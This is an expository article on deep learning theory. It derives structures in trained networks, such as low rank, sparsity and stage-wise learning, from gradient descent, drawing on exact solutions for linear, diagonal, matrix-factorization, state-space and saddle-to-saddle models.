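# Deriving the structure of trained neural networks from gradient descent and data

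## The structures found in trained networks and what it would take to derive them

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program runs examples, called the training data, through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. Nobody chooses the final weights, and the procedure usually includes no instruction to organize them, yet researchers who examine trained networks keep reporting structure. Weight matrices act mainly along a few directions, most units are inactive on any one input, and groups of units seem to perform separate tasks. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal parts, mostly treats such structure as something to look for. A derivation would start from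 the data and the training rule and show how the structure follows from them.

### A network with two weights

In the simplest kind of network, each layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed function σ to every entry, giving σ(Wz + b). A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the layer's activations, one for each unit (or neuron). The loss is a single number that measures how far the final outputs are from the correct ones.

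Without σ and b, a network with two inputs and one output computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 1, the network's output is w₁ + 2w₂. The loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero. The output is then 0, the error is −1, and the gradient (the error times the inputs) is (−1, −2). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2) and the output to 0.5. The next step moves the weights to (0.15, 0.3) and the output to 0.75. The error halves with each step, and the weights converge to (0.2, 0.4).

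But (0, 1/2), (1, 0) and (−9, 5) also fit the example perfectly, so they have the same loss as (1/5, 2/5). Every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (1, 2), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). They converge to (1/5, 2/5), where that line meets the set of perfect fits. This is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses the same equation to show how much the result of training depends on the network's architecture. The example replaces each weight with a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², so each input now passes through two equal weights in a row, with hidden activations u₁ and 2u₂ in between. The data, loss and training rule stay the same. But gradient descent on the u's changes each w at a speed proportional to its current size, so a weight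 near zero changes slowly, and w₂, which has the larger input, grows faster than w₁. If both w's start at 0.0001 and the steps are infinitely small (a limit called gradient flow), training ends near (0.007, 0.496). As the starting value shrinks towards zero, the end point tends to (0, 1/2), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, in which w₁ has dropped out.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Zhao cautions that the preferred solution may or may not do well on new data. The bias depends on the training rule as well as the network's architecture. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) describes a known example from classification, where the margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, relative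 to the size of the weights. Gradient descent maximizes the margin when size is measured by the sum of the squared weights. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes it when size is measured by the sum of their absolute values, and so favours solutions with few nonzero weights.

### Five structures and how to measure them

A matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and a matrix is low-rank if that number is small relative to the matrix's dimensions. Training rarely leaves a singular value at exactly zero, so experimenters often prefer the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1 has rank 10 but stable rank 1.09, which better reflects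 that it stretches one direction much more than the others.

A network can be sparse in its weights or in its activations. Its weights are sparse if most of them are near zero, measured by the share whose magnitude is below some threshold. Its activations are sparse if most units are inactive on any one input, measured by the average share of active units. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. For example, a ReLU unit with no zero weights will still fire rarely if its bias is very negative.

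Low rank and sparsity in a weight matrix also don't imply each other. A 100 × 100 matrix of ones has rank 1 and no zeros, while the identity matrix of that size is 99% zeros and has full rank. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey of methods for recovering signals from few measurements, explains that the two properties are also hard to encourage together. Each has a standard penalty, but adding the two penalties does no better, in general, than using the better one alone. Up to constants, 60 measurements hold enough information to recover a 1000 × 1000 matrix of rank 1 whose nonzero entries sit in 30 rows and 30 columns, but the combined penalty needs about 2,000. This result concerns signal recovery, not training, but it is a reason to distrust any argument that proves separate biases towards low rank and sparsity and then adds them up.

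A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data has its own unit or direction. The opposite case is the polysemantic neuron, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as responding to several unrelated concepts. Experimenters who built the data and know its factors can score disentanglement by varying one factor at a time and measuring how much of each unit's variation comes from its most influential factor. The choice between units and directions matters, because two units that hold a + b and a − b both mix the factors a and b, yet each factor has its own direction in the space of the two units. This score can't be computed for natural images or text, because nobody has a list of their factors.

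Modularity is the division of a network into parts that interact weakly and do different jobs. The usual score for it, Q, comes from network science. For a given split of the units into groups, Q is the share of total connection strength that falls inside groups minus the share expected under random wiring. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) takes the highest value of Q over all possible splits. Researchers can compute Q from the weights or from correlations between the units' activity, and *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) distinguishes the two as structural and functional modularity.

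Structural modularity and functional specialization need to be distinguished. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studies networks made of two sub-networks with adjustable wiring between them. For two equal halves, the modularity measure Q cannot exceed 0.5, and a Q of 0.35 means that 85% of the connections stay inside a half. Even at that level, the halves could show little or no specialization, and clear specialization appeared only when the separation was extreme.

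A modularity score also needs a baseline. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided trained networks into clusters, measured how much connection strength crossed between them, and repeated the measurement on 320 copies of each network with shuffled weights. The results depended a good deal on the dataset. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) was more modular than all its shuffled copies, compared with two-thirds of those trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The trained networks were still "rather monolithic" in absolute terms, so a network can be more modular than chance without being very modular.

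Compositional representations or computations combine reusable parts, as a sentence combines words. This is the hardest of the five properties to define precisely. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) proposes a ratio of description lengths, C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that produces the representation Z, W is a set of symbolic descriptions, one for each input, and K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program when W is given. The ratio is large if a short program can produce a complicated representation from W, which requires a simple rule for turning symbols into activations. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the paper outlines an estimation strategy but leaves the details to later work. Experimenters more often test behaviour instead. For example, they train a network on red circles and blue squares, then test it on red squares.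 This test is practical, but a network could pass it without having reusable internal parts.

### Lazy and rich training

None of these structures can develop inside a network whose internals do not change, and in lazy training they barely change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared a network with its linearization, the straight-line approximation to the network around its initial weights. Any network stays close to its linearization for the first few steps of training, but in lazy training it stays close until the end.

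The cause is the scale of the network's output. Suppose the output is multiplied by a constant α and is zero at the start of training. If α is large, the weights only need to move a distance of order 1/α for the output to reach the target. The network's response to each weight hardly changes over that distance, so the straight-line approximation stays good and the hidden activations stay close to their random starting values. If α is small, the weights must move far to fit the data and the hidden activations change along the way, which theorists call rich training.

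Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment that shows the contrast clearly. A teacher network with three ReLU units labels two-dimensional inputs, and a student network with 200 units learns to imitate it. The student's output is α times the average over its units. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and rotate until they cluster along the directions of the teacher's. With α = 30, they barely move, although the loss still falls. Someone who looked only at the loss curves could miss this difference. So could someone who measured only the rank of the student's first weight matrix, which is at most two in both cases because the matrix has two columns.

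The original experiment by Chizat and colleagues used 20 student units and varied the size of the initial weights, which has a similar effect to varying α. In a larger version with 100-dimensional inputs, the student did worse on new data as training became lazier. Chizat and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A wide version of VGG-11, a standard image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearized. Lost representation learning may not explain the whole gap, because the linearized network reached only 61.0% accuracy on its training data, which they attribute to a badly conditioned optimization problem. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) provides a cleaner example, using an XOR task (answer yes if exactly one of two conditions holds) with one region of the inputs left out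 of training. Rich networks formed low-dimensional representations and classified the missing region correctly, while lazy networks did neither.

Lazy and rich are the ends of a scale, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that networks in the middle generalize best on some tasks. It is hard to tell where a given network sits on this scale. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tests whether common indicators correctly rank two-layer networks trained at five known levels of richness. Test accuracy barely varied with richness, and the amount of weight change, the obvious indicator, gave the wrong order in some regimes.

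Theorists can solve the training of nonlinear networks most completely in the lazy regime, but networks trained in that regime learn almost no internal structure to explain.

### What would count as a derivation

A derivation needs premises and a checkable conclusion. Simon and colleagues list four components that characterize a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task (in practice the loss), and the learning rule, which includes the initial weights and settings such as the step size. A derivation has to specify all four. In the two-weight example, for instance, changing only the architecture changed the answer from (1/5, 2/5) to (0, 1/2).

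A theorist can write down three of these premises exactly, but not the data, because no one has a mathematical description of natural images or of English. Simon and colleagues list the search for such a description among their open problems. Proofs usually substitute an invented distribution, such as inputs drawn from a bell curve, so their conclusions are proved only for that distribution. If a proof assumes that the data consists of a few independent factors and shows that the network finds them, it explains something about training but leaves open whether real data has that structure.

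The conclusion of a derivation should be a quantity, such as a stable rank or a Q score, so that a measurement could contradict it. A claim like "the network learns meaningful features" is too vague to test this way.

Claims in this literature also differ in strength. The weakest is that a structure is optimal, meaning that it is the best by some stated criterion among all the weight settings that fit the data. In the example, (1/5, 2/5) has the smallest sum of squares, which is a geometric fact that doesn't depend on training. A stronger claim is that training reaches the structure. Zhao's lemma shows that *if* gradient flow from zero reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squares. Showing that it does reach a perfect fit takes another calculation, which in this example shows that the error decays as e^(−5t). The calculation takes one line for two weights, but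 it may take most of the effort for nonlinear networks, and many results don't include it.

The strongest claim predicts the measured form numerically, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and a decay rate of 5 that can be compared with an actual run. A formula can also give accurate numbers without a proof. Simon and colleagues describe one, the neural feature ansatz, that often gives the main directions of a trained network's first-layer weights with striking accuracy, though theorists have only partly explained it. The formula is computed from the trained network's sensitivity to changes in its inputs, so it relates two properties of the trained network without deriving either from the data.

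*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that most rigorous results on implicit bias concern small or linear networks under idealized training rules. Researchers disagree about how far such theory can extend to large models.

### The assumptions waiting for a theory

Simon and colleagues name four working assumptions of interpretability research that a theory should make precise and, where necessary, challenge. Linear representability is the assumption that features correspond to directions in activation space. Locality means that features, and the circuits that compute with them, are located in particular parts of the model. Sparsity here means that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs, so it concerns activity rather than weights. Compositionality means that complex representations and computations arise from simpler, modular ones.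 Simon and colleagues want to know when each assumption holds and in what sense it follows from training dynamics and the statistics of the data.

All four rely on the word "feature", which has no agreed formal definition. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes researchers for using the word both for the property (a curve, positive sentiment) and for the part of the network that represents it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word is applied to single neurons, to directions and to nodes in circuits, and argues that this loose usage reflects a real disagreement. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature operationally, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts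 a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition deliberately leaves the mathematical form open. It is workable for an experimenter, who can find a candidate structure and intervene on it, but less helpful to someone trying to prove that features are linear or sparse, who first needs a mathematical definition. Simon and colleagues list defining a feature as an open problem.

Many researchers believe that deep networks favour simple functions, but theorists have made this belief exact only in very specific settings. As a second open problem, Simon and colleagues ask whether training minimizes some definite measure of complexity among the functions with low loss, and whether minimizing it would produce the sparse features and circuits described in interpretability research. Their candidate measures include the length of the shortest program, the size of the smallest circuit and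 the norm of the weights. If one of them were right, a single principle might account for several of the five structures. The two-weight network gives some reason for caution, because rewiring it changed the quantity minimized from the sum of squares to the sum of absolute values.

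## Networks whose training can be solved exactly: low rank and sparse weights

The two-weight network had one output and one training example. With more outputs and examples, the simplest network whose internal weights can take on a structure is the two-layer linear network. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, with no σ or b in between. A single layer with the matrix W = W₂W₁ would give the same output, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns, because gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ rather than W itself. For this reason *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

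### One equation for each mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of this network for the squared error. They assume whitened inputs, which means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. Training then depends on the data only through Σ, the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs, and gradient flow follows

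τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The bracket contains the correlations that the network has not yet learned.

The singular value decomposition splits Σ into modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the inputs with one direction in the outputs, and its singular value s gives the strength of the correlation between them. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the initial weights are aligned with these modes: W₁ sends each input direction to a hidden direction of its own, and W₂ sends that hidden direction to the matching output direction. The modes then never mix, and two numbers describe each of them, its strength p in the first layer and its strength q in the second:

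τ dp/dt = q(s − pq),  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

These equations keep p² − q² constant, so if p and q start equal they stay equal. The strength of the mode in the whole network is a = pq. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a), and with p = q this becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. If the mode starts at strength a₀, the solution is

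a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

and the mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

In a one-layer network, the corresponding equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode that starts at zero reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ, whatever its s. The second layer multiplies the right-hand side by 2a, so while a is small, growth is slow and roughly exponential, at rate 2s/τ. Small differences in s then produce large differences in strength.

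### Low rank from a small start

Suppose Σ has three modes, with s = 4, 1 and 0.25. The times to half strength depend heavily on the starting strength:

| Final strength s | Time from a₀ = 0.001 | Time from a₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0τ | 0.46τ |
| 1 | 3.5τ | 1.10τ |
| 0.25 | 11.0τ | 0.81τ |

From the smaller start, the network learns the modes one at a time. At 5τ their strengths are about 4.00, 0.96 and 0.012, so a network that stops there effectively has rank two. Its exact rank is three throughout, because no mode is ever exactly zero. The stable rank doesn't help much either. It is 1.06 at 5τ and 1.07 at the end of training, because the strongest mode dominates the sum both times. In this example, the clearest measure is the number of modes above some threshold.

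With the larger initial value of 0.1, the weakest mode reaches half strength before the middle one because it starts at 40% of its final value. In the formula for the half-strength time, a very small a₀ makes the logarithm nearly the same for every mode, so the factor 1/s determines the order. When a₀ is comparable to s, the logarithm affects the order as much as 1/s does.

If training continues, though, the network learns even the weakest mode and ends with W₂W₁ = Σ. The product W₂W₁ therefore has low rank only temporarily, unless training stops early, Σ itself has low rank, or the hidden layer is narrow. A network with a narrow hidden layer converges to the best approximation to Σ that its width allows. The equation explains the order in which modes add to the rank during training, but not why a fully trained network would have a lower rank than its data require.

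### Without whitening or alignment

Real inputs are correlated, and Saxe and colleagues extend the solution to them for the case where the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes' input directions. If the input varies along a mode's direction with variance v, the equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − va), and the mode ends at strength s/v. The order of learning is still set by s, not by final strength. For example, a mode with s = v = 4 and a mode with s = v = 1 both end at strength 1, but starting from a₀ = 0.001, the first gets halfway in 0.86τ and the second in 3.5τ. Saxe and colleagues found that the directions approximately match on MNIST. When they don't match, the modes interact and the solution no longer applies.

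The assumption of equal layer strengths is less restrictive. If p² − q² is small but not zero, the learning time is still proportional to τ/s, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Alignment looks like the least realistic premise, because nobody initializes a network with the singular vectors of its own training data. Saxe and colleagues tested it by training a network with 32 hidden units on 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a tree-shaped random process. Starting from small random weights, the modes of the linear network followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because they competed for hidden units. A network with a tanh nonlinearity (an S-shaped curve) in its hidden layer behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. They expect their solutions to become less accurate once the weights are large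 enough for the nonlinearity to matter, and the stages that nonlinear networks pass through need separate arguments.

The evidence therefore supports alignment as an approximation when the initial weights are small and random. The derivation depends more on small initialization, because it separates the learning times and makes the other premises nearly true.

### Sparse weights from a diagonal network

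Since a low-rank matrix need not be sparse, individual weights can vanish by the same mechanism only if each has a growth equation of its own. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a network with this property, the diagonal linear network. Each input passes through its own hidden units, with no cross-connections, and the total weight on input i is

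βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

This is the squared-weight example from the introduction, with a subtracted square so that weights can be negative. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so every βᵢ starts at zero. α must be nonzero, because at α = 0 every gradient is zero and the weights would never change.

Take one training example with inputs 2 and 1 and correct output 2, so that any weights with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it. Gradient flow changes uᵢ and vᵢ at rates proportional to their own sizes, in opposite directions. If k stands for the error accumulated during training, then uᵢ = α e^(kxᵢ) and vᵢ = α e^(−kxᵢ), where xᵢ is the input, and therefore

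βᵢ = α²(e^(2kxᵢ) − e^(−2kxᵢ)).

Both weights share the same k, and training ends when k is large enough for the fit to be perfect.

If α is large, a tiny k is enough. The exponentials are then almost linear, so the weights are nearly proportional to the inputs and come out close to (0.8, 0.4), the fit with the smallest sum of squares, as in lazy training. If α is small, k must be large. The first weight is then about α²e^(4k) and the second about α²e^(2k), so the first is about e^(2k) times the second. As α shrinks, the weights approach (1, 0), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Solving for k gives weights of about (0.80, 0.39) for α = 1, (0.95, 0.10) for α = 0.1, and (0.995, 0.010) for α = 0.01.

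Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version for any number of inputs and examples. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimizes the sum over i of α²q(βᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log |z|. Large α therefore gives the sum of squares, and small α gives the sum of absolute values, up to a correction that shrinks only logarithmically. The theorem doesn't require whitening or alignment, so its assumptions about the data are weaker than those in the solution of Saxe and colleagues, but it does assume that training reaches a perfect fit.

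The theorem also assumes the diagonal wiring. The weights are sparse in the input coordinates because this wiring keeps the coordinates separate, so the theorem does not show that a fully connected layer would have sparse weights.

The preference for few nonzero weights can reduce the number of training examples needed to predict well on new data. Suppose that only r of d inputs affect the correct output, and that the inputs are random and independent. The fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values then needs on the order of r log d examples, while the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d.

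### How small is small?

In the example above, the unwanted weight ends near α, so α = 0.01 is small enough for most purposes, partly because one input is twice the other. If the inputs were 1 and 0.9 and the correct output 1, the second weight would end near α^0.2, and reducing it to 0.01 would require α ≈ 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues' general guarantee of a nearly sparse solution also requires an exponentially small α, and they prove that for some problems α cannot be much larger.

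Training from such a small initialization is also slow. The point where all the weights are zero is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, and the closer training starts to a saddle, the longer it takes to leave. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that running experiments truly in the small-initialization limit may be impractical.

Using three or more layers reduces the problem, because the weight on each input is then a difference of cubes or higher powers, and α only has to shrink polynomially with the desired accuracy. At every depth, the limit is still the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a little surprising, because an explicit penalty on the squared weights (as in weight decay) would minimise a different measure at each depth.

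If some hidden units start larger than others, the solution changes for large α, but this effect disappears as α goes to zero. At a fixed initial size, greater width weakens the bias toward sparsity and low rank. In a linear network with k hidden units and random initial weights, Woodworth and colleagues find that the relevant scale is the size of the initial product matrix multiplied by √k. An initial size of 0.01 therefore counts as 0.1 with 100 hidden units and as 1 with 10,000, so a wide network can train lazily even when its initial output is close to zero. They prove this for a restricted class of training data, and their experiments on recovering low-rank matrices agree with it.

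For deep ReLU networks, they report that standard initializations are close to the edge of the lazy regime. It is therefore unclear whether the small-initialization theorems describe networks trained in the usual way, even setting aside the size of those networks.

### What does matrix factorization minimize?

In the problem that Saxe and colleagues solved, the data determine every entry of W. In matrix completion, the training examples are only some of the entries of an unknown matrix, such as the ratings that some viewers gave to some films, and the network has to fill in the rest. If W = W₂W₁ and nothing limits the rank, infinitely many matrices fit the known entries, but gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find one of low rank.

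Given the result for diagonal networks, a natural guess is that training minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) had already conjectured this for gradient flow in the limit of small initialization, in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*. In their experiments with 50 × 50 matrices, gradient descent found solutions with a low nuclear norm even when there were far too few measurements to recover the original matrix.

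The paper proves the conjecture only when the measurements commute. Each training example gives a weighted sum of the entries of W, and the weights form a matrix. Two such matrices A and B commute if AB = BA. Symmetric matrices that commute share their eigenvectors. If training starts from a multiple of the identity matrix, W keeps those eigenvectors too, and only its eigenvalues change. The problem then reduces to a diagonal network with one weight per eigenvalue, and small initialization favours the solution whose eigenvalues have the smallest sum. If the measurements do not commute, the directions of movement interfere with each other, and W can reach values that the proof doesn't cover. Measurements of single entries do not commute in general, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary matrix completion.

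Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, looked at the path of training instead. For a product of N matrices, they show that each singular value σ of W changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) × g,

where g measures how much the loss would fall if that singular value grew. With N = 2 and the data of Saxe and colleagues, g is s − σ, and the logistic equation comes back, up to the unit of time. The new equation holds for any smooth enough loss, with no need for whitening or for weights aligned with the data. It does require a balanced start, W₂W₂-style equality between neighbouring layers in which each layer has the same strengths along the same hidden directions. Small random weights satisfy this approximately. The price of the generality is that the singular vectors can rotate during training, so the equation describes a tendency and is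 not a full solution.

The tendency becomes stronger with depth. If one singular value is 1 and another is 0.001, and g is the same for both, the larger one grows 1,000 times as fast in a two-layer network and 10,000 times as fast in a three-layer network.

Arora and colleagues then compared the two accounts on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With many known entries, gradient descent and nuclear norm minimization both recovered the original matrix, which fits both accounts. With fewer known entries, gradient descent found matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than nuclear norm minimization did, especially with three or more layers. (Effective rank is another continuous version of rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1.) A smaller initialization strengthened this preference at two layers but made no visible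 difference at three or four.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, consider a 2 × 2 matrix with an unknown entry x in the top left corner, 0 in the bottom right and 1 in the other two corners. Its determinant is always −1, so it has rank two for every x. At x = 0 both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank has fallen from 2 to about 1.06. The matrix approaches rank one only as x goes to infinity, but keeping any norm near its minimum requires x to stay within a bounded range.

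Which of these happens depends on the sign of the determinant of W. In a product of two or more matrices, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it, so the determinant keeps its initial sign. Suppose that sign is positive, which has probability one half for the usual random initializations. As training fits the known entries, the top right and bottom left entries approach 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0. The determinant stays positive only if the product of the top left and bottom right entries exceeds the product of the other two, which is about 1. The top left entry therefore has to grow without limit in absolute value. When the loss has fallen to 0.0001, that value must be about 70 or more.

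On this problem, training sends every norm of W to infinity while bringing W ever closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen assume a balanced start and, for most initializations, that the loss goes to zero. They prove convergence only for two layers starting from a multiple of the identity, and rely on experiments in other cases. The result is also robust to some change in the data. If the bottom right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, the norms stay finite but still end far above their minimum.

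Since x never settles, this example technically falls outside the nuclear norm conjecture, which assumes that training has a limit. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that does refute the conjecture, and proposes a replacement called greedy low-rank learning. This procedure first fits the data as well as it can with a rank-one matrix. If the loss can still fall, it adds a tiny component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest and trains again with rank two. It keeps raising the rank in this way until no new direction reduces the loss.

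Li and colleagues argue that two-layer factorization follows the same path when its initial weights are infinitesimally small. Near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is almost constant, and the weights grow exponentially along its eigenvectors, fastest along the leading one. If the two largest growth rates are 4 and 1, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of e³, about 20, in every unit of time. By the time the weights are large enough to change the gradient, they are close to rank one. Training then approaches a saddle, where a rank-one matrix cannot reduce the loss further, and the next direction starts to grow from almost nothing. This early growth may also explain why the random initial weights in Saxe and colleagues' simulations behaved as if they were aligned.

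The equivalence needs assumptions, including a unique fastest direction at each step. For networks with three or more layers, Li and colleagues prove a matching result for the early part of training, when the weights start at a small multiple of the identity. In these deeper networks, the match depends much less on how small the initial weights are, which agrees with the finding that depth helps diagonal networks.

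The greedy account fits the evidence best. It is consistent with the nuclear norm's success in special cases and its failure in others, and it predicts the intermediate stages of training as well as the end point. Training need not minimize rank, because finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits given data is computationally hard in the worst case, and a greedy procedure can miss it. Nor does training minimize any norm in general, even in two-layer linear networks, which theorists can analyze almost completely. This weakens the hope that training minimizes some definite measure of complexity.

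### Training sequences that prevent greedy learning

In every model so far, the slow growth near zero came from the architecture, because a product of layers has a vanishing gradient at zero whatever the data are. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which the slow growth also depends on the data.

A state space model reads a sequence of numbers one at a time. At each step it multiplies its internal state by a matrix A and adds a multiple of the new number, and its output is a weighted sum of the state's entries. Some language models use layers of this type as a cheaper alternative to transformers. If A is diagonal with entries aⱼ, and the input and output weights are all 1, the output after a sequence of three numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ is the sum over j of

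x₃ + aⱼx₂ + aⱼ²x₁.

Gradient descent changes aⱼ in proportion to this expression's derivative, x₂ + 2aⱼx₁. If x₂ is zero, only 2aⱼx₁ remains, so an entry near zero moves slowly and speeds up as it grows, like a mode in a two-layer network. If x₂ is not zero, it pushes every entry away from zero immediately, however small the entry is.

Slutzky and colleagues derive the same equation for sequences of any length. When the second-to-last number in each training sequence is small, a few entries of A grow while the rest stay near zero, so A has low rank. This greedy learning generally does not occur when some sequences have large numbers near the end, even if the initialization is equally small.

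This affects predictions on new data. Slutzky and colleagues let a small teacher model label the training sequences and trained a much larger student on them. They prove that, in one such setting, the student also predicts correctly on sequences longer than those it trained on, provided that every training sequence ends in two zeros and contains no negative numbers, and that at least one sequence is not all zeros. They also prove that adding certain other sequences can make the student fail on longer sequences, even though the teacher labelled the added sequences correctly. The proof fixes the input and output weights and uses a specific two-dimensional teacher. In experiments, they report the same kind of failure in a wider range of settings, including a nonlinear network of this type trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

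Earlier theory did not reveal the problem because it modeled the training set as infinitely many random sequences. Under that assumption and some mild conditions, the student always learns to handle longer sequences.

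## Nonlinear networks that learn in stages

Linear networks that start from small weights learn one direction at a time, and the loss barely falls while the next direction is still growing. Many nonlinear networks have similar loss curves, with long plateaus between sudden drops. Theorists can rarely solve the training of these networks exactly, so they study the places where it slows down. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue that the plateaus have a common cause in several architectures. Training slows near a saddle where the network computes a function that a narrower one could compute, and moves away once the network starts using another unit or direction.

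### Narrow networks inside wide ones

A network with one hidden ReLU unit, incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, outputs v·ReLU(u·x). If we train it until it fits the data as well as one unit can, then add a second unit whose weights are all zero, the output stays the same. Gradient descent doesn't change the new unit's weights, because the gradient of its outgoing weight is proportional to its activation, the gradient of its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, and both the activation and the outgoing weight are zero. The two-unit network is therefore stuck, even though a second unit could usually reduce the loss.

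Zhang and colleagues prove that every stationary point of a narrow network reappears in wider networks of the same architecture. One can embed it by adding a zero unit, or by duplicating a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies. If a unit's response scales with its incoming weights, as a ReLU unit's does, the copies' incoming weights can also differ in scale. In a linear network, the extra unit can be any linear combination of the others. In the simulations, training passed near saddles with zero units, scaled copies or linear combinations, but not near those with only exact duplicates.

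These relations also persist as the weights change. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and a zero unit stays at zero. While such a relation holds, the network behaves as if it had fewer units. A suitable nudge at a saddle breaks one relation, and gradient flow then follows a path to another stationary point, along which the network has one more effective unit. These results hold for a general class of layers, including layers inside deep networks. But they only show that the paths exist, and training from random weights might not follow them.

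On this account, a solution is simple if the architecture can express it with few units:

| Architecture | Unit | A simpler solution has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hidden neuron | Lower rank |
| ReLU | Hidden neuron | Fewer kinks, the places where the output bends |
| Convolutional | Kernel, a small filter that slides across an image | Fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | Head, which mixes information between positions in a sequence | Fewer heads |

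The same function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another. If each unit outputs a multiple of (u·x)², two units can compute the product x₁x₂ exactly, as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate this product, and closer approximations need more units.

### Why one unit or direction grows first

A network follows a path with one extra unit only if something grows much faster than everything else near the saddle. In linear networks, the data determine what grows fastest, because a direction with a larger singular value grows faster in all the units at once. Zhang and colleagues find a different cause in networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights. This class includes linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax normalization.

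The simplest equation of the quadratic kind is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller has only reached 0.083. If both starting values are ten times smaller, the smaller unit has only reached 0.009 when the larger reaches 1. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the smaller unit would have reached 0.9 in both cases. Small random differences between units are therefore enough to make them grow one after another.

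Zhang and colleagues used simulations to check predictions that follow from this difference. Adding units to a linear network had little effect on its plateaus, but adding heads to linear self-attention shortened them, because more random starting values leave smaller gaps between the largest ones. Making all the relevant singular values of the data equal removed the intermediate plateaus in the linear network but only shortened those in self-attention. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that the data contain several components of different strengths.

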